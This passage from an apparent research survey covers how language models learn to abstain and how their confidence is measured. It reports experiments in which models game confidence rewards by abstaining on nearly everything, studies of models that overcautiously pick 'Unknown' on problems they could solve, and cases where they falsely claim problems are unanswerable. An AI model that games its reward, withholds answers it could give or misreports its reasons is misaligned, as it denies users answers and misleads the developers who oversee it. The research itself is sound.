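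The next table compares the methods on Natural Questions with Llama 3.1 8B. The rates come from Gao and colleagues, and the last three columns are derived from those rates.

| Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Accuracy on answered questions | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only a prompt | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | 41% | −17 | −127 |
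| R-Tuning | 24.8% | 56.8% | 18.4% | 57% | 6 | −30 |
| Accuracy reward only | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% | 56% | 13 | −75 |
| TruthRL | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 75% | 23 | 0.4 |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 72% | 26 | −7 |

KARL gives more right answers than TruthRL but also more wrong ones. If each right answer earns one point, KARL scores higher unless each wrong answer loses more than about 1.5 points. Gao and colleagues rank the methods by a reliability score that puts KARL first on every dataset, but that score has no adjustable penalty for errors. The case for KARL is stronger on other topics. On biomedical questions, it scores higher than TruthRL unless the penalty exceeds about 3.4 points.

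KARL is less cautious because of how it defines a solvable question. Suppose groups contain eight responses and the model has a 20% chance of getting a question right. If it attempts the question all eight times, there is an 83% chance that at least one attempt succeeds. If one does, the question counts as solvable, and abstaining earns no more than a wrong guess. TruthRL favours abstaining on that question because its threshold is 50%.

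Most of the gain also seems to come from mixing in the accuracy reward. When Gao and colleagues used the KARL reward alone throughout training, the model got 36.0% right and 14.0% wrong, close to TruthRL's result. When they used only the accuracy reward in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining, and the second stage could not restore abstention because there were no abstentions left to reward.

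TIAR, by Pan and colleagues, keeps TruthRL's rewards but changes the strength of the training signal for abstentions. Let $\hat p$ be the share of attempted answers in a group that are right. After the usual normalisation, TIAR adds $1-2\hat p$ to the signal for each abstention. This encourages abstention on a question where every attempt fails and discourages it where every attempt succeeds. The adjustment is zero when half the attempts succeed, so TIAR keeps TruthRL's 50% threshold but strengthens the signal on either side of it.

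Pan and colleagues apply the adjustment after the normalisation. They first tried putting it directly into the reward, but this raised the group's average reward on hard questions and so weakened the signal for the rare right answers. Average accuracy with this version was 0.76 points lower than with TruthRL.

The two diagnoses conflict. When every attempt in a group is wrong, TIAR strengthens the push towards abstention that Gao and colleagues blame for the collapse. Pan and colleagues did not see a collapse, but their training run of 20 steps on only 656 questions may have been too short for one to develop.

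The evidence that TIAR improves on TruthRL is weak. TIAR had the better balance of precision and recall on 17 of 31 test sets from AbstentionBench, and chance alone would produce at least that many wins about 36% of the time. Average accuracy was nearly the same for both methods. Each result comes from a single training run, and the language model that graded the responses had agreed with human graders only 82.3% of the time in an earlier check.

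### How models game the training

The last section showed that some confidence rewards give a higher score to a deliberate error than to an honest attempt. Tan and colleagues tested whether models learn to exploit this in practice. They trained Qwen 3 4B on hard mathematics problems from the DeepMath dataset and used a second model to identify abstentions. Qwen abstained on about 3% of the problems before training, 98.8% after training on the Brier reward, and 99.9% after training on the logarithmic reward.

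Neither reward gave points for correct answers, and the grader counted an abstention as a wrong answer, so the model could earn almost the maximum by replying "Unknown" with a confidence near zero. When Tan and colleagues modified the Brier reward to add one point for each correct answer, the model abstained on only about 1% of the problems.

Partial gaming is harder to notice. Tan and colleagues also trained the model on a set of reading questions from which they had removed some of the source texts, so that many questions were hard or impossible to answer from what remained. The results for Qwen 3 4B were:

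| Reward | Right | Abstained | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31% | 13% | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| Accuracy only | 44% | 3% | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| Brier plus a point for correctness | 42% | 13% | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Logarithmic plus a point for correctness | 33% | 40% | 0.09 | 0.88 | 0.14 |
| Brier alone | 1% | 94% | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.004 |

The model that learned to answer almost nothing has by far the best scores on all three measures of confidence, because calibration is easy when answers are deliberately wrong. The model trained on the logarithmic reward with the extra point also scores better on confidence than the one trained on the sound Brier version, although it gets a fifth fewer questions right. Confidence measures alone would therefore favor the wrong model, so studies need to report accuracy alongside them.

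The developer wanted the model to attempt every question and report an honest confidence. The partly gamed model instead abstained on 7% of the easy questions, 45% of the medium ones and 66% of the hard ones. Under its reward, abstaining scores higher than answering whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%. That threshold is best for a user who considers one wrong answer as bad as 1.8 right answers are good, so the abstentions can look like good judgement. But nobody chose the threshold, and a user who would have accepted a 40% chance of being right never sees the answer.

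Whether a model learns to exploit the loophole depends on how hard the questions are for it. On DeepMath, the same logarithmic reward with the extra point did not harm Qwen 3 4B, which got 79% of the problems right and abstained on under 1%. When Tan and colleagues rewarded only accuracy, the older and smaller Qwen 2.5 3B got between 39% and 53% of those problems right, depending on their difficulty. Its accuracy fell to practically zero under the logarithmic reward with the extra point.

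Models can also earn a reward for truthful long answers by writing less. Wang and colleagues split each long response into separate factual claims and rewarded it only if every claim was correct. On FActScore, a test of facts in long answers, the share of Qwen3-4B's responses with no false claim rose from 5% to 44%, but the average response shrank from 16.6 claims to 5.2. The trained models declined to answer about 30% of the questions, and a response with no claims counted as correct, so part of the improvement came from abstention. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the model for making more claims, it wrote more but was the least accurate of the variants they tried.

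### Whether models follow a stated scoring rule

If models followed a scoring rule written in the prompt, developers would not need to train a separate model for each penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues tested whether 11 models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-Reasoner, follow such a rule. They gave the models questions from school mathematics, medical exams and graduate-level science, told them the penalty for a wrong answer, allowed them to abstain and asked them to maximise their expected score.

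The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, and raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 made almost no difference. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. A model that answers everything and gets 10% wrong loses about 9 points per question on average, while one that always abstains loses nothing. Models trained for long reasoning did no better than the others.

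Kalai and colleagues' test of four leading models from late 2025, described in the last section, was slightly more encouraging because those models abstained more as the penalty rose, but still far too little. The two studies used different questions, so they don't establish that models improved over the year. Both suggest that a sentence about the stakes is a weak way to control abstention in a model that hasn't been trained to use that information.

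Training a model to adjust its abstention to a stated penalty has had limited success so far. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model on MATH with a penalty in each prompt drawn at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. The model abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points across models trained separately for each penalty. A model trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, scored slightly better than the one trained with varying penalties. The model trained with varying penalties seems to have learned one level of caution suited to the average and to have mostly ignored the variation.

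### How far learned abstention carries over

Caution learned on one subject spreads to others, though sometimes as a general reluctance to answer. Gao and colleagues trained only on short factual questions and then tested Llama 3.1 8B on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. After TruthRL, the model abstained on 28.1% of these tasks, and its correct answers fell from 64.3% to 53.4%. KARL lowered accuracy less, to 62.5%, with 11.3% abstention. Mohamadi and colleagues had a better result in medicine, where a model trained on one set of exam questions showed the same trade-off between errors and coverage on a second, unseen set.

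Changing the prompt can affect abstention more than changing the subject of the questions. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues used training prompts, half of which told the model to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When they removed this instruction from every test prompt, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions, where the right response is to abstain, fell to zero.

This is surprising, because half of the training prompts had also lacked the instruction. Perhaps the model abstained so rarely without it during training that there was nothing for the reward to reinforce. KARL's failed variant lost the ability to abstain in this way. Whatever the cause, the model had learned to abstain when told that it could. Wang and colleagues advise developers to put the instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. Whoever writes the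 system prompt can therefore also switch the behaviour off by deleting the instruction.

#### When an "Unknown" option causes abstention

Models can also abstain too often when given the option. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three commercial models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite) 1,000 logic problems, each with a conclusion that was either true or false. When the only options were "True" and "False", the models got 79.4% right on average. With "Unknown" as a third option, they chose it for 34.5% of the problems, and accuracy fell to 59.5%.

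Ling and colleagues then repeated the problems on which the models had abstained, this time without the third option. The models got about 66% right, where guessing would give 50%. When asked separately why they had abstained, they nearly always replied, falsely, that the problem could not be answered.

The 66% figure is weaker evidence than it first appears. A model could reach it by solving only about a third of these problems and guessing the rest. Whether abstaining on them was a mistake also depends on the penalty for an error. At 66% accuracy, answering is worthwhile only if that penalty is less than about twice the credit for a right answer. The extra option made the models more cautious, but their abstentions were still somewhat informative, since the models were right on about 91% of the problems they still answered.

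A stronger reason to suspect the prompt is that when Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with "Cerulean" or "Triangular", the models chose the irrelevant word almost as often. They conclude that models have learned to imitate the surface pattern of abstaining. But one model explained that it was using "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty, which suggests that the models may have been unsure and chosen the only option that let them express it. The experiment does show that the option affects how uncertain a model must be before it abstains.

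Adding "Unknown" barely changed the results on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and general knowledge. Its effect also varied by model, and was stronger in the small instruction-tuned Gemma 4 models than in the versions without that tuning, though the gap had largely closed at 26 and 31 billion parameters. Ling and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning rewards the same reply whether a question has no answer or is merely too hard. R-Tuning does something similar by applying the label "I don't know" to every question the model gets wrong.

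### Trained abstention compared with a confidence threshold

The last section described an alternative to training abstention, in which the model always gives an answer with a confidence and the deployer sets a threshold. Che and colleagues read that confidence from the hidden state, whereas Mohamadi and colleagues tested the approach on MATH using stated confidence. They trained a model on the Brier reward plus a point for correctness, then discarded its low-confidence answers. This model did as well as Reinforced Hesitation when errors carried no penalty, but the models trained to abstain scored higher when errors were penalized, especially when the penalty was large.

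In this comparison, trained abstention does better than a threshold when the penalty is known, a separate model is trained for that penalty, and the test questions resemble the training questions. A threshold is more flexible because the developer can change it without retraining. It also keeps the answer available for the user to judge, unlike trained abstention.

When a model abstains, a user can often get an answer by asking again. Mohamadi and colleagues tested a method that repeats the question until the model answers, and accepts that first answer. With up to 64 attempts, the puzzle model trained with a penalty of 1 went from 77.5% right to 92.5%, and its abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%. Roughly four in five of the recovered answers were right, compared with about 95% of the answers given on the first attempt. The extra answers are useful if errors do little harm. They also show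 that a trained abstention can depend on chance, and that a user who keeps pressing "regenerate" can undo much of the caution that the developer trained into the model.

Asking several models in turn is a more controlled version of the same idea. On MATH, Mohamadi and colleagues asked the most cautious model first and passed the question to a less cautious one after each abstention. Using all five models gave 90.0% right and 10.0% wrong, averaging 1.58 queries per problem. A majority vote over 16 answers from the model trained without a penalty gave 91.05% right, but took about ten times as many queries. Leaving out the least cautious model gave 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong, hardly different from using only the model trained with a penalty of 1. The main benefit was therefore reaching high coverage with fewer queries.

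### Why the cause of an abstention remains unclear

A model that starts abstaining after training may have estimated its chance of being right, or it may have learned that certain kinds of question tend to lose points. In the island puzzles, for example, complexity grows with the number of inhabitants, which is visible in the prompt, so a model could abstain more on hard puzzles partly by counting the inhabitants. Or the wording of the prompt may have triggered the abstention, as in the experiments with the missing instruction and the "Unknown" option.

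Counting right answers, wrong answers and abstentions can't distinguish these explanations, because each could produce the same totals on a given test. Forcing the model to answer helps a little. For example, it showed that ignorance was not why Che and colleagues' collapsed model had stopped answering. But a forced answer shows only what the model can produce, not whether it had any estimate of its own reliability when it abstained.

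The model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide too. Ling and colleagues found that in 40.6% of the unwarranted abstentions, the model had already reached the correct conclusion in its reasoning before choosing "Unknown". That share is uncertain because the separate classifier they used to read the conclusions failed to recover the correct label for about a third of the problems even without the "Unknown" option. To find out whether a model had a usable estimate of its own accuracy, researchers have to measure its token probabilities and hidden states directly.

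## Measurement experiments: internal signals compared with what models say

Measurement experiments leave the model unchanged. Researchers ask it questions with known answers and record its hidden states, token probabilities, repeated answers or stated confidence. They then check how well each signal separates right answers from wrong ones.

### How researchers compute the signals

A linear probe reads confidence from a hidden state. Building one takes four steps:

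1. Run the model on questions with known answers and save the hidden state at one layer and one token position.
2. Label each of the model's answers right or wrong.
3. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the hidden state.
4. Test it on questions that played no part in the fitting.

If $\mathbf h$ is the hidden state, the probe's confidence is

$$c=\sigma(\mathbf w^{\top}\mathbf h+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

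Fitting sets the weights $\mathbf w$ and the offset $b$. The weights define a direction, and the confidence depends on how far the hidden state lies along it. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, fitted such a probe at every layer of Qwen3-1.7B. Kazei compressed each hidden state from 2,048 numbers to 16 before the regression. With only 784 questions, a regression on all 2,048 could easily fit noise.

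Linear probes seem to work about as well as non-linear ones. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) tested both and got its best results from linear probes. In *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026), which reads a related signal from the model's attention, logistic regression did about as well as a neural network.

The token position matters more. A probe at the last token of the prompt can only forecast, because the model has not written anything yet. A probe on the answer tokens can also use what the model wrote.

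Uncertainty signals based on token probabilities need no training. One common signal is the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, averaged over the answer. Entropy is low when the model puts nearly all the probability on one token at each step. Another signal, P(True), comes from asking the model whether its answer is correct. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) calculates it as the probability of "Yes" as the first token of the reply, divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, P(True) is 0.75.

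*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) computes semantic entropy from five answers to the same question, sampled with some randomness. A second, smaller language model puts two answers in the same cluster if each implies the other, so "Rod Steiger" and "It was Rod Steiger" count as one answer. If $p_c$ is the share of answers in cluster $c$, then

$$\text{SE}=-\sum_c p_c\ln p_c .$$

Suppose the question is who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. The correct answer is Rod Steiger.

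| Five sampled answers | Cluster shares | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Steiger five times | 100% | 0 |
| Steiger four times, Poitier once | 80%, 20% | 0.50 |
| Steiger three times, Poitier once, Tracy once | 60%, 20%, 20% | 0.95 |
| Five different actors | 20% each | 1.61 |
| Poitier five times | 100% | 0 |

The last row is wrong every time and gets the same score as the first.

Semantic entropy probes, which Kossen and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoid the need to sample several answers to every new question. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) sampled ten answers to each question and labeled the question inconsistent if its semantic entropy was above the median. They then trained a linear probe to predict this label from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. The trained probe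 needs only one pass through the prompt, but it predicts whether the model's answers would disagree, so it too can miss an error that the model makes consistently.

### Early results, 2022–2024

Kadavath and colleagues argued in 2022 that language models "mostly know what they know", based partly on P(True). In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on hidden states to detect false statements, and Kuhn and colleagues found that semantic entropy detects errors better than raw token probabilities. Orgad and colleagues reported in 2024 that information about truthfulness is concentrated at the tokens containing the exact answer. According to Kazei, probes in this literature typically predicted correctness with 80–90% accuracy, but few studies checked how well a classifier could predict correctness from the question alone.

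### Three signals on the same questions

Ghosh and colleagues compared stated confidence, a semantic entropy probe and agreement among ten samples on the same 842 questions, using small Qwen2.5 models from 2024. They first rescaled each signal to match accuracy on separate questions. The models answered 28% of the 842 questions correctly.

Besides the ECE, they report a quantity called resolution, which comes from splitting the Brier score into three parts:

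$$\text{Brier}=\text{reliability}-\text{resolution}+\text{uncertainty}.$$

Reliability measures miscalibration, much as the ECE does. Resolution measures how far each confidence group's accuracy differs from the overall accuracy, so it is high when a signal separates right answers from wrong ones. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy and is about 0.202 here. The first row below, added for comparison, shows a model that states 28% confidence every time.

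| Signal | ECE (10 groups) | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 28% | 0 | 0 | 0.202 |
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

The constant has the best ECE and sampling has the worst. The Brier score reverses this order because sampling separates right answers from wrong ones about twice as well as stated confidence does. Stated confidence looks well calibrated mainly because it stays close to the overall accuracy after rescaling. The probe's ECE rises from 0.034 to 0.050 with 15 groups instead of 10.

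The probe comes close to the sampling result with about a tenth of the compute. It might have done better if Ghosh and colleagues had trained it to predict correctness instead of disagreement.

Stated confidence also depends on how the researcher asks for it. Ghosh and colleagues asked for a number from 0 to 100, for one of five verbal labels, and for a decision to answer or pass, with 1 point for a right answer and −2 for a wrong one. The rank correlations between the three formats ranged from −0.07 to 0.25. In 13,121 of 15,000 cases the model gave a number of at least 90, yet it passed in 27% of those cases. Under that scoring rule, answering has a higher expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right is above two-thirds, so a model that acted on its stated confidence would have answered in all of those cases.

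Results were similar for Gemma 3 4B, another small model. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that 97.7% of the model's stated confidences were at the top of the scale, and their AUROC was 0.55, barely above chance. Token entropy had an AUROC of 0.70, and probes on the hidden states ranged from 0.62 to 0.84, depending on the layer and token position.

Larger commercial models state more useful confidences. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured an AUROC of 0.73 for the stated confidence of Anthropic's Sonnet and 0.68 for that of Google's Gemini on tasks such as fact-checking and spotting deception. Outside researchers cannot probe these models' hidden states, so they cannot compare them with stated confidence in the models where it is most informative.

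### Probes against token probabilities

Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, compared token probabilities with a classifier trained on activations from the model's answer. They averaged results over six models and three tasks: multiple-choice questions, calls to software tools and summaries of scientific papers.

The score evaluates the decisions of a user who trusts an answer only when the model's confidence is above a threshold, and it is averaged over all thresholds. It is 1 if every decision is right and 0 if every decision is wrong. A user who knows only the model's overall accuracy would score 0.75 if that accuracy is 50%, and more if the accuracy is higher or lower.

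| Confidence estimate | Multiple choice | Tool calls | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw token probability | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Rescaled token probability | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Middle-layer activations | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

Raw token probability scores below 0.75 on all three tasks, so users would have done better to ignore it and rely on the model's overall accuracy. Rescaling corrects most of this shortfall and doesn't require access to activations. Using activations as well adds almost nothing on summaries, 0.03 on multiple-choice questions, and a large gain on tool calls.

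Other probes measure how the model responds to a disturbance. *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2025) nudged the final hidden states and trained a classifier on the responses. On multiple-choice and open-ended versions of a general-knowledge test, this cut ECE by about 55% and Brier score by 21% compared with the strongest earlier method, and raised AUROC by 6 points.

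### Where sampling or simple entropy does as well

Sampling usually does better than the simplest scores from a single pass. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports these results on one dataset:

| Signal | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Average token entropy | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| P(True) | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

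Token entropy is also erratic. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), token entropy's AUROC for one Olmo-3 model was 0.80 on AIME math competition problems but 0.39 on MATH-500, another set of math problems. A value below 0.5 means wrong answers tended to have lower entropy than right ones, so a threshold set on the first benchmark would have favored wrong answers on the second. Entropy computed over the sampled answers was much steadier, with an average AUROC between 0.83 and 0.88 in all eight models.

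Part of the weakness may come from averaging, which can hide one uncertain word among many confident ones. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) combines the average token entropy with the maximum. Across eight question-answering benchmarks and ten models, this score's performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of methods that sample several answers. A user with access to token probabilities may therefore not need to sample several answers or use hidden states for questions like these.

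A probe can also do better than entropy on one task and no better on another within the same study. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, gave three open-weight models 4,000 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions about well-known and obscure subjects, and collected six answers to each. In all three models, a probe on the last token of the prompt was better than the entropy of the first answer token at predicting whether any of the six answers would be right. But abstentions made up 68–92% of the cases where none of the six was right, so the probe was largely predicting whether the model would abstain. With abstentions excluded, the probe still did better than entropy in two of the three models. It was no better than entropy in any model at distinguishing errors that the model repeated in most samples from errors that varied.

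Semantic entropy does badly on TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions that models tend to repeat with confidence. *The Confidence Manifold* reports an AUROC of 0.58 there for semantic entropy and 0.77–0.92 for probes.

#### Combining signals

Since probes and semantic entropy fail on different questions, combining them should help. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tested this with four models. On TriviaQA, the better single signal varied by model, and the two signals were only moderately correlated. Many right and wrong answers had a semantic entropy of exactly zero, but the probe still gave them different scores. Combining the signals worked better than using either alone in most settings, and the main exception was a medical dataset.

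The gain from combining signals depends on what is already available. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, probed a 2.6-billion-parameter model early in its reasoning. The probe predicted errors, but it added no measurable predictive value once agreement among several finished answers to the same question was available. In Shi and colleagues' study, hidden-state methods on Qwen3.5-9B gave no consistent gain in choosing between a human's answer and the model's.

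### Recall or truth?

A probe might detect whether the model is recalling something about the subject of the question rather than whether the answer is true. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) makes this its central objection to reading truthfulness from hidden states.

A model asked for the birthplace of someone who rarely appears in its training data produces a plausible city with little to base it on. Asked where Barack Obama was born, a model might say Chicago because the two names often occur together in that data. This answer is also wrong, but the model reached it by the same kind of recall that would have produced "Honolulu".

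Cheang and colleagues had two open-weight models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, complete 12,293 sentences about people's parents, spouses and dates of birth. They then blocked the flow of information from the person's name and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They classified an error as association-driven if the change was larger than the average change for right answers. The remaining errors, which they put in a second group, depended little on the name and mostly concerned unfamiliar people.

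The table shows how well four signals separated each kind of error from right answers in LLaMA-3-8B, measured by AUROC.

| Signal | Errors about unfamiliar subjects | Association-driven errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Token probability | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Wikipedia page views of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |

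Page views detect errors about unfamiliar subjects almost as well as the model's hidden states do, even though they come from outside the model. This suggests that much of a probe's success on such questions comes from distinguishing famous people from obscure ones. Page views and token probability detect association-driven errors no better than chance.

#### The refusal-tuning test

If a model's hidden states separate only one kind of error from correct answers, training the model to abstain should work only for that kind. Cheang and colleagues tested this with refusal tuning, which resembles R-Tuning. They fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on 1,000 errors about unfamiliar subjects, each paired with an abstention, and 1,000 correct answers, which they left unchanged.

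On new questions, the model abstained on 82% of those where it had made errors about unfamiliar subjects, but on only 28% of those where it had made association-driven errors. The latter rate was about the same as for questions it had answered correctly (29.5%). Training on association-driven errors instead raised abstention on new errors of that kind to only 33%.

If the rates from the first version applied to all 12,293 sentences, they would remove about 73% of LLaMA's errors and 30% of its right answers. Association-driven errors, which the model's internal signals often fail to reveal, would make up about 43% of the remaining errors, up from 16% of all errors before.

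The way errors were classified exaggerates the contrast somewhat. By definition, association-driven errors depend on the person's name at least as much as a typical right answer does, so the two are bound to look somewhat alike. But Cheang and colleagues also found that, in the hidden states at the last token, these errors overlap almost completely with right answers, while the other errors form a separate cluster. The definition does not guarantee that result. How much the objection matters in practice depends on what people ask about. Association-driven errors made up about 29% of the errors on the most popular subjects, but very few of the errors on the least popular.

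### How much the question alone predicts

A probe may also succeed because the hidden state contains information about the question. Hard questions often look different from easy ones, and a classifier can exploit this without access to the model. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), for example, prompt length alone predicted better than chance whether a model's code would work. The study therefore removed the linear effect of length from every dimension of the hidden state before testing the probe.

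Kazei used a broader control, in which four classifiers used features of the question, including its words, length, topic and expected difficulty, to predict whether the model would answer correctly. The probe was credited only with accuracy beyond that of the best classifier. On Kazei's 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema, the probe for Qwen3-1.7B beat the best classifier by only 2.4 percentage points, which is within the noise. On questions about obscure facts from before the training cut-off, it did 2.5 points worse than the best classifier.

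Predicting the model's own abstentions worked better. In distinguishing upcoming abstentions from upcoming wrong answers, the probe added 7.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B. For Llama 3.2 3B it added 2.2 points, which is within the noise. On PopQA and TriviaQA, however, a probe for that model's abstentions added 18 and 25 points.

This makes sense, because the model determines whether it abstains, whereas the correctness of an answer depends on facts outside the model. But a clear gain here is not evidence that the model has estimated its own ignorance. The probe was at least partly detecting the word the model was about to write: Qwen's abstentions nearly all began "As of my knowledge cutoff", and when Kazei translated the probe's direction into words, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all forms of "as".

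Ghosh and colleagues ran a similar check on their semantic entropy probes. In 9 of 11 tests on factual questions, the probe at the first layer where it worked did no better than a classifier that used only the words of the question. At their best layers, the probes averaged an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.81 for the word classifier. That gap overstates the probes' advantage, because the study kept only the tests in which the probe beat the word classifier at some layer.

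Kirin found the same problem with reasoning. On a first set of synthetic logic puzzles, a probe on the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.52 for token probabilities. On a second set, token probabilities combined with six facts about each puzzle, such as proof length, matched the probe's AUROC of 0.68. Adding the probe to this combination raised the AUROC to 0.73, but the gain could be due to chance.

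### Evidence for a signal beyond the question

Some models carry a sizeable correctness signal that the question text alone doesn't provide. Kazei repeated the control on PopQA and TriviaQA with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. For Llama 3.2 3B, the probe was 24.9 points more accurate than the best question classifier on PopQA and 21.3 points more accurate on TriviaQA. For Qwen3-1.7B, the gains were 4.4 and 9.6 points.

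Kazei suspects that Llama's gain comes from its training. Meta's report on Llama 3 describes a stage that taught the model to decline questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, and the Qwen3 and Gemma reports describe nothing similar. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by changing the training of a single model. Abstentions do not explain the gain, since most of it (20.8 and 17.7 points) remained when Kazei excluded them. Size doesn't explain it either, because Qwen3-4B is larger than the Llama model and gained only 5.8 points on PopQA.

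Whatever its cause, the Llama result is stronger evidence against the objection about question text than against the objection about recall, because a probe that detected only whether the model recalls something about the subject could still separate many right answers from wrong ones on PopQA.

Kirin compares two answers to the same puzzle, so neither the question's difficulty nor the familiarity of its subject can explain a difference in the probe's scores. The puzzles state all the necessary facts, so the model does not need to recall anything about a person or place. In 73 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time, with a 95% interval of 64% to 83%.

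However, classifiers that read only the first 48 tokens of the model's written reasoning did about as well as the probe. In most pairs, the wrong answer also reached its conclusion sooner, and in the remaining pairs the probe was near chance. The probe may therefore have been detecting which answer concluded sooner, which is also visible in the text. A similar test on school mathematics problems gave 53%, too close to chance to be conclusive.

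TruthfulQA offers more direct evidence against the recall objection, because it tests common misconceptions, which are much like association-driven errors. On this benchmark, the probes in *The Confidence Manifold* separated true from false answers when semantic entropy barely could, and Sadeghi and Becker's probes reached an AUROC of 0.96–0.98. But Sadeghi and Becker's probes were applied to true and false answers supplied by the benchmark, so they may have partly detected differences in wording. In Cheang and colleagues' own data, the LLaMA probe scored 0.69 on association-driven errors, clearly above chance. Hidden states therefore seem to contain some information about truth beyond recall, though on this evidence it is too weak to catch most association-driven errors.

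### Present in the hidden state, but not necessarily used

A successful probe shows that a linear formula can extract information about correctness from a hidden state, but not that the model uses this information when it answers, abstains or states a confidence. Researchers train the probe separately from the model on labelled examples, and it can use anything that correlates with the labels. In the coding study, for instance, a probe could predict correctness from the length of the prompt, even if length had no influence on how the model wrote its code.

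Sadeghi and Becker found direct evidence that the direction that best detects a property in a model's hidden states can be a poor one for changing that property. In all three of their models, adding the direction that best detected truthful answers to the hidden states shifted the model towards true answers only 21–64% as much as adding the difference between the average "true" and "false" states, with side effects held equal. Kazei pushed Qwen3-1.7B's hidden states along the direction that predicted correctness and found no consistent effect on its answers, but pushing along the abstention direction changed how the answers began.

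## Intervention experiments: how internal confidence produces an abstention

To test whether a model uses its confidence when it abstains, researchers have to change the confidence and check whether the abstentions change with it. Kumaran and colleagues did this in a four-phase study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026.

### One set of questions, four conditions

They turned 1,000 factual questions from SimpleQA into multiple-choice questions with four options, then varied the conditions:

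1. The model had to pick one of the four options. The researchers recorded the probability of its choice, rescaled to match accuracy on 1,000 other questions. They also asked separately for a stated confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".
2. The model could also abstain by choosing "5". The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them did.
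3. The researchers steered the model's hidden states towards higher or lower confidence while it answered 500 of the questions under the phase 2 prompt.
4. The prompt told the model to abstain if its confidence was below a threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%.

Confidence measured while the model can abstain may already reflect its decision to abstain. The researchers therefore used the confidence from phase 1 to predict what the model did in phases 2 and 4. Their main results for those phases come from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. For phase 3, they steered the open-weight Gemma 3 27B.

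GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right in phase 1. When it could abstain, it did so on 56.6% of them, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong. Its accuracy on answered questions rose only to 69.1%. These totals imply that it would have got about 60% of the abstained questions right, so abstaining on them was worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer was more than about 1.5 times the reward for a right one.

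GPT-4o became less likely to abstain as its phase 1 confidence rose, and it was equally likely to answer or abstain at about 77% confidence. By Chow's rule, that threshold is optimal when the penalty for an error is 3.3 times the reward for a right answer. The shift from abstaining to answering was gradual. According to the fitted curve, the model still abstained about 27% of the time at 97% confidence and answered about 27% of the time at 57% confidence.

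Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether something other than confidence could explain the abstentions. They measured each question's difficulty, how closely Wikipedia text matched it, and its wording and topic. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect as any of these. But confidence alone predicted individual abstentions poorly, scoring 0.11 on a scale where 0 is no better than using the overall abstention rate and 1 is perfect prediction. The control for wording and topic was also fairly weak, because it kept only 23% of the variation in the numerical representation of the questions.

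### Steering confidence up and down

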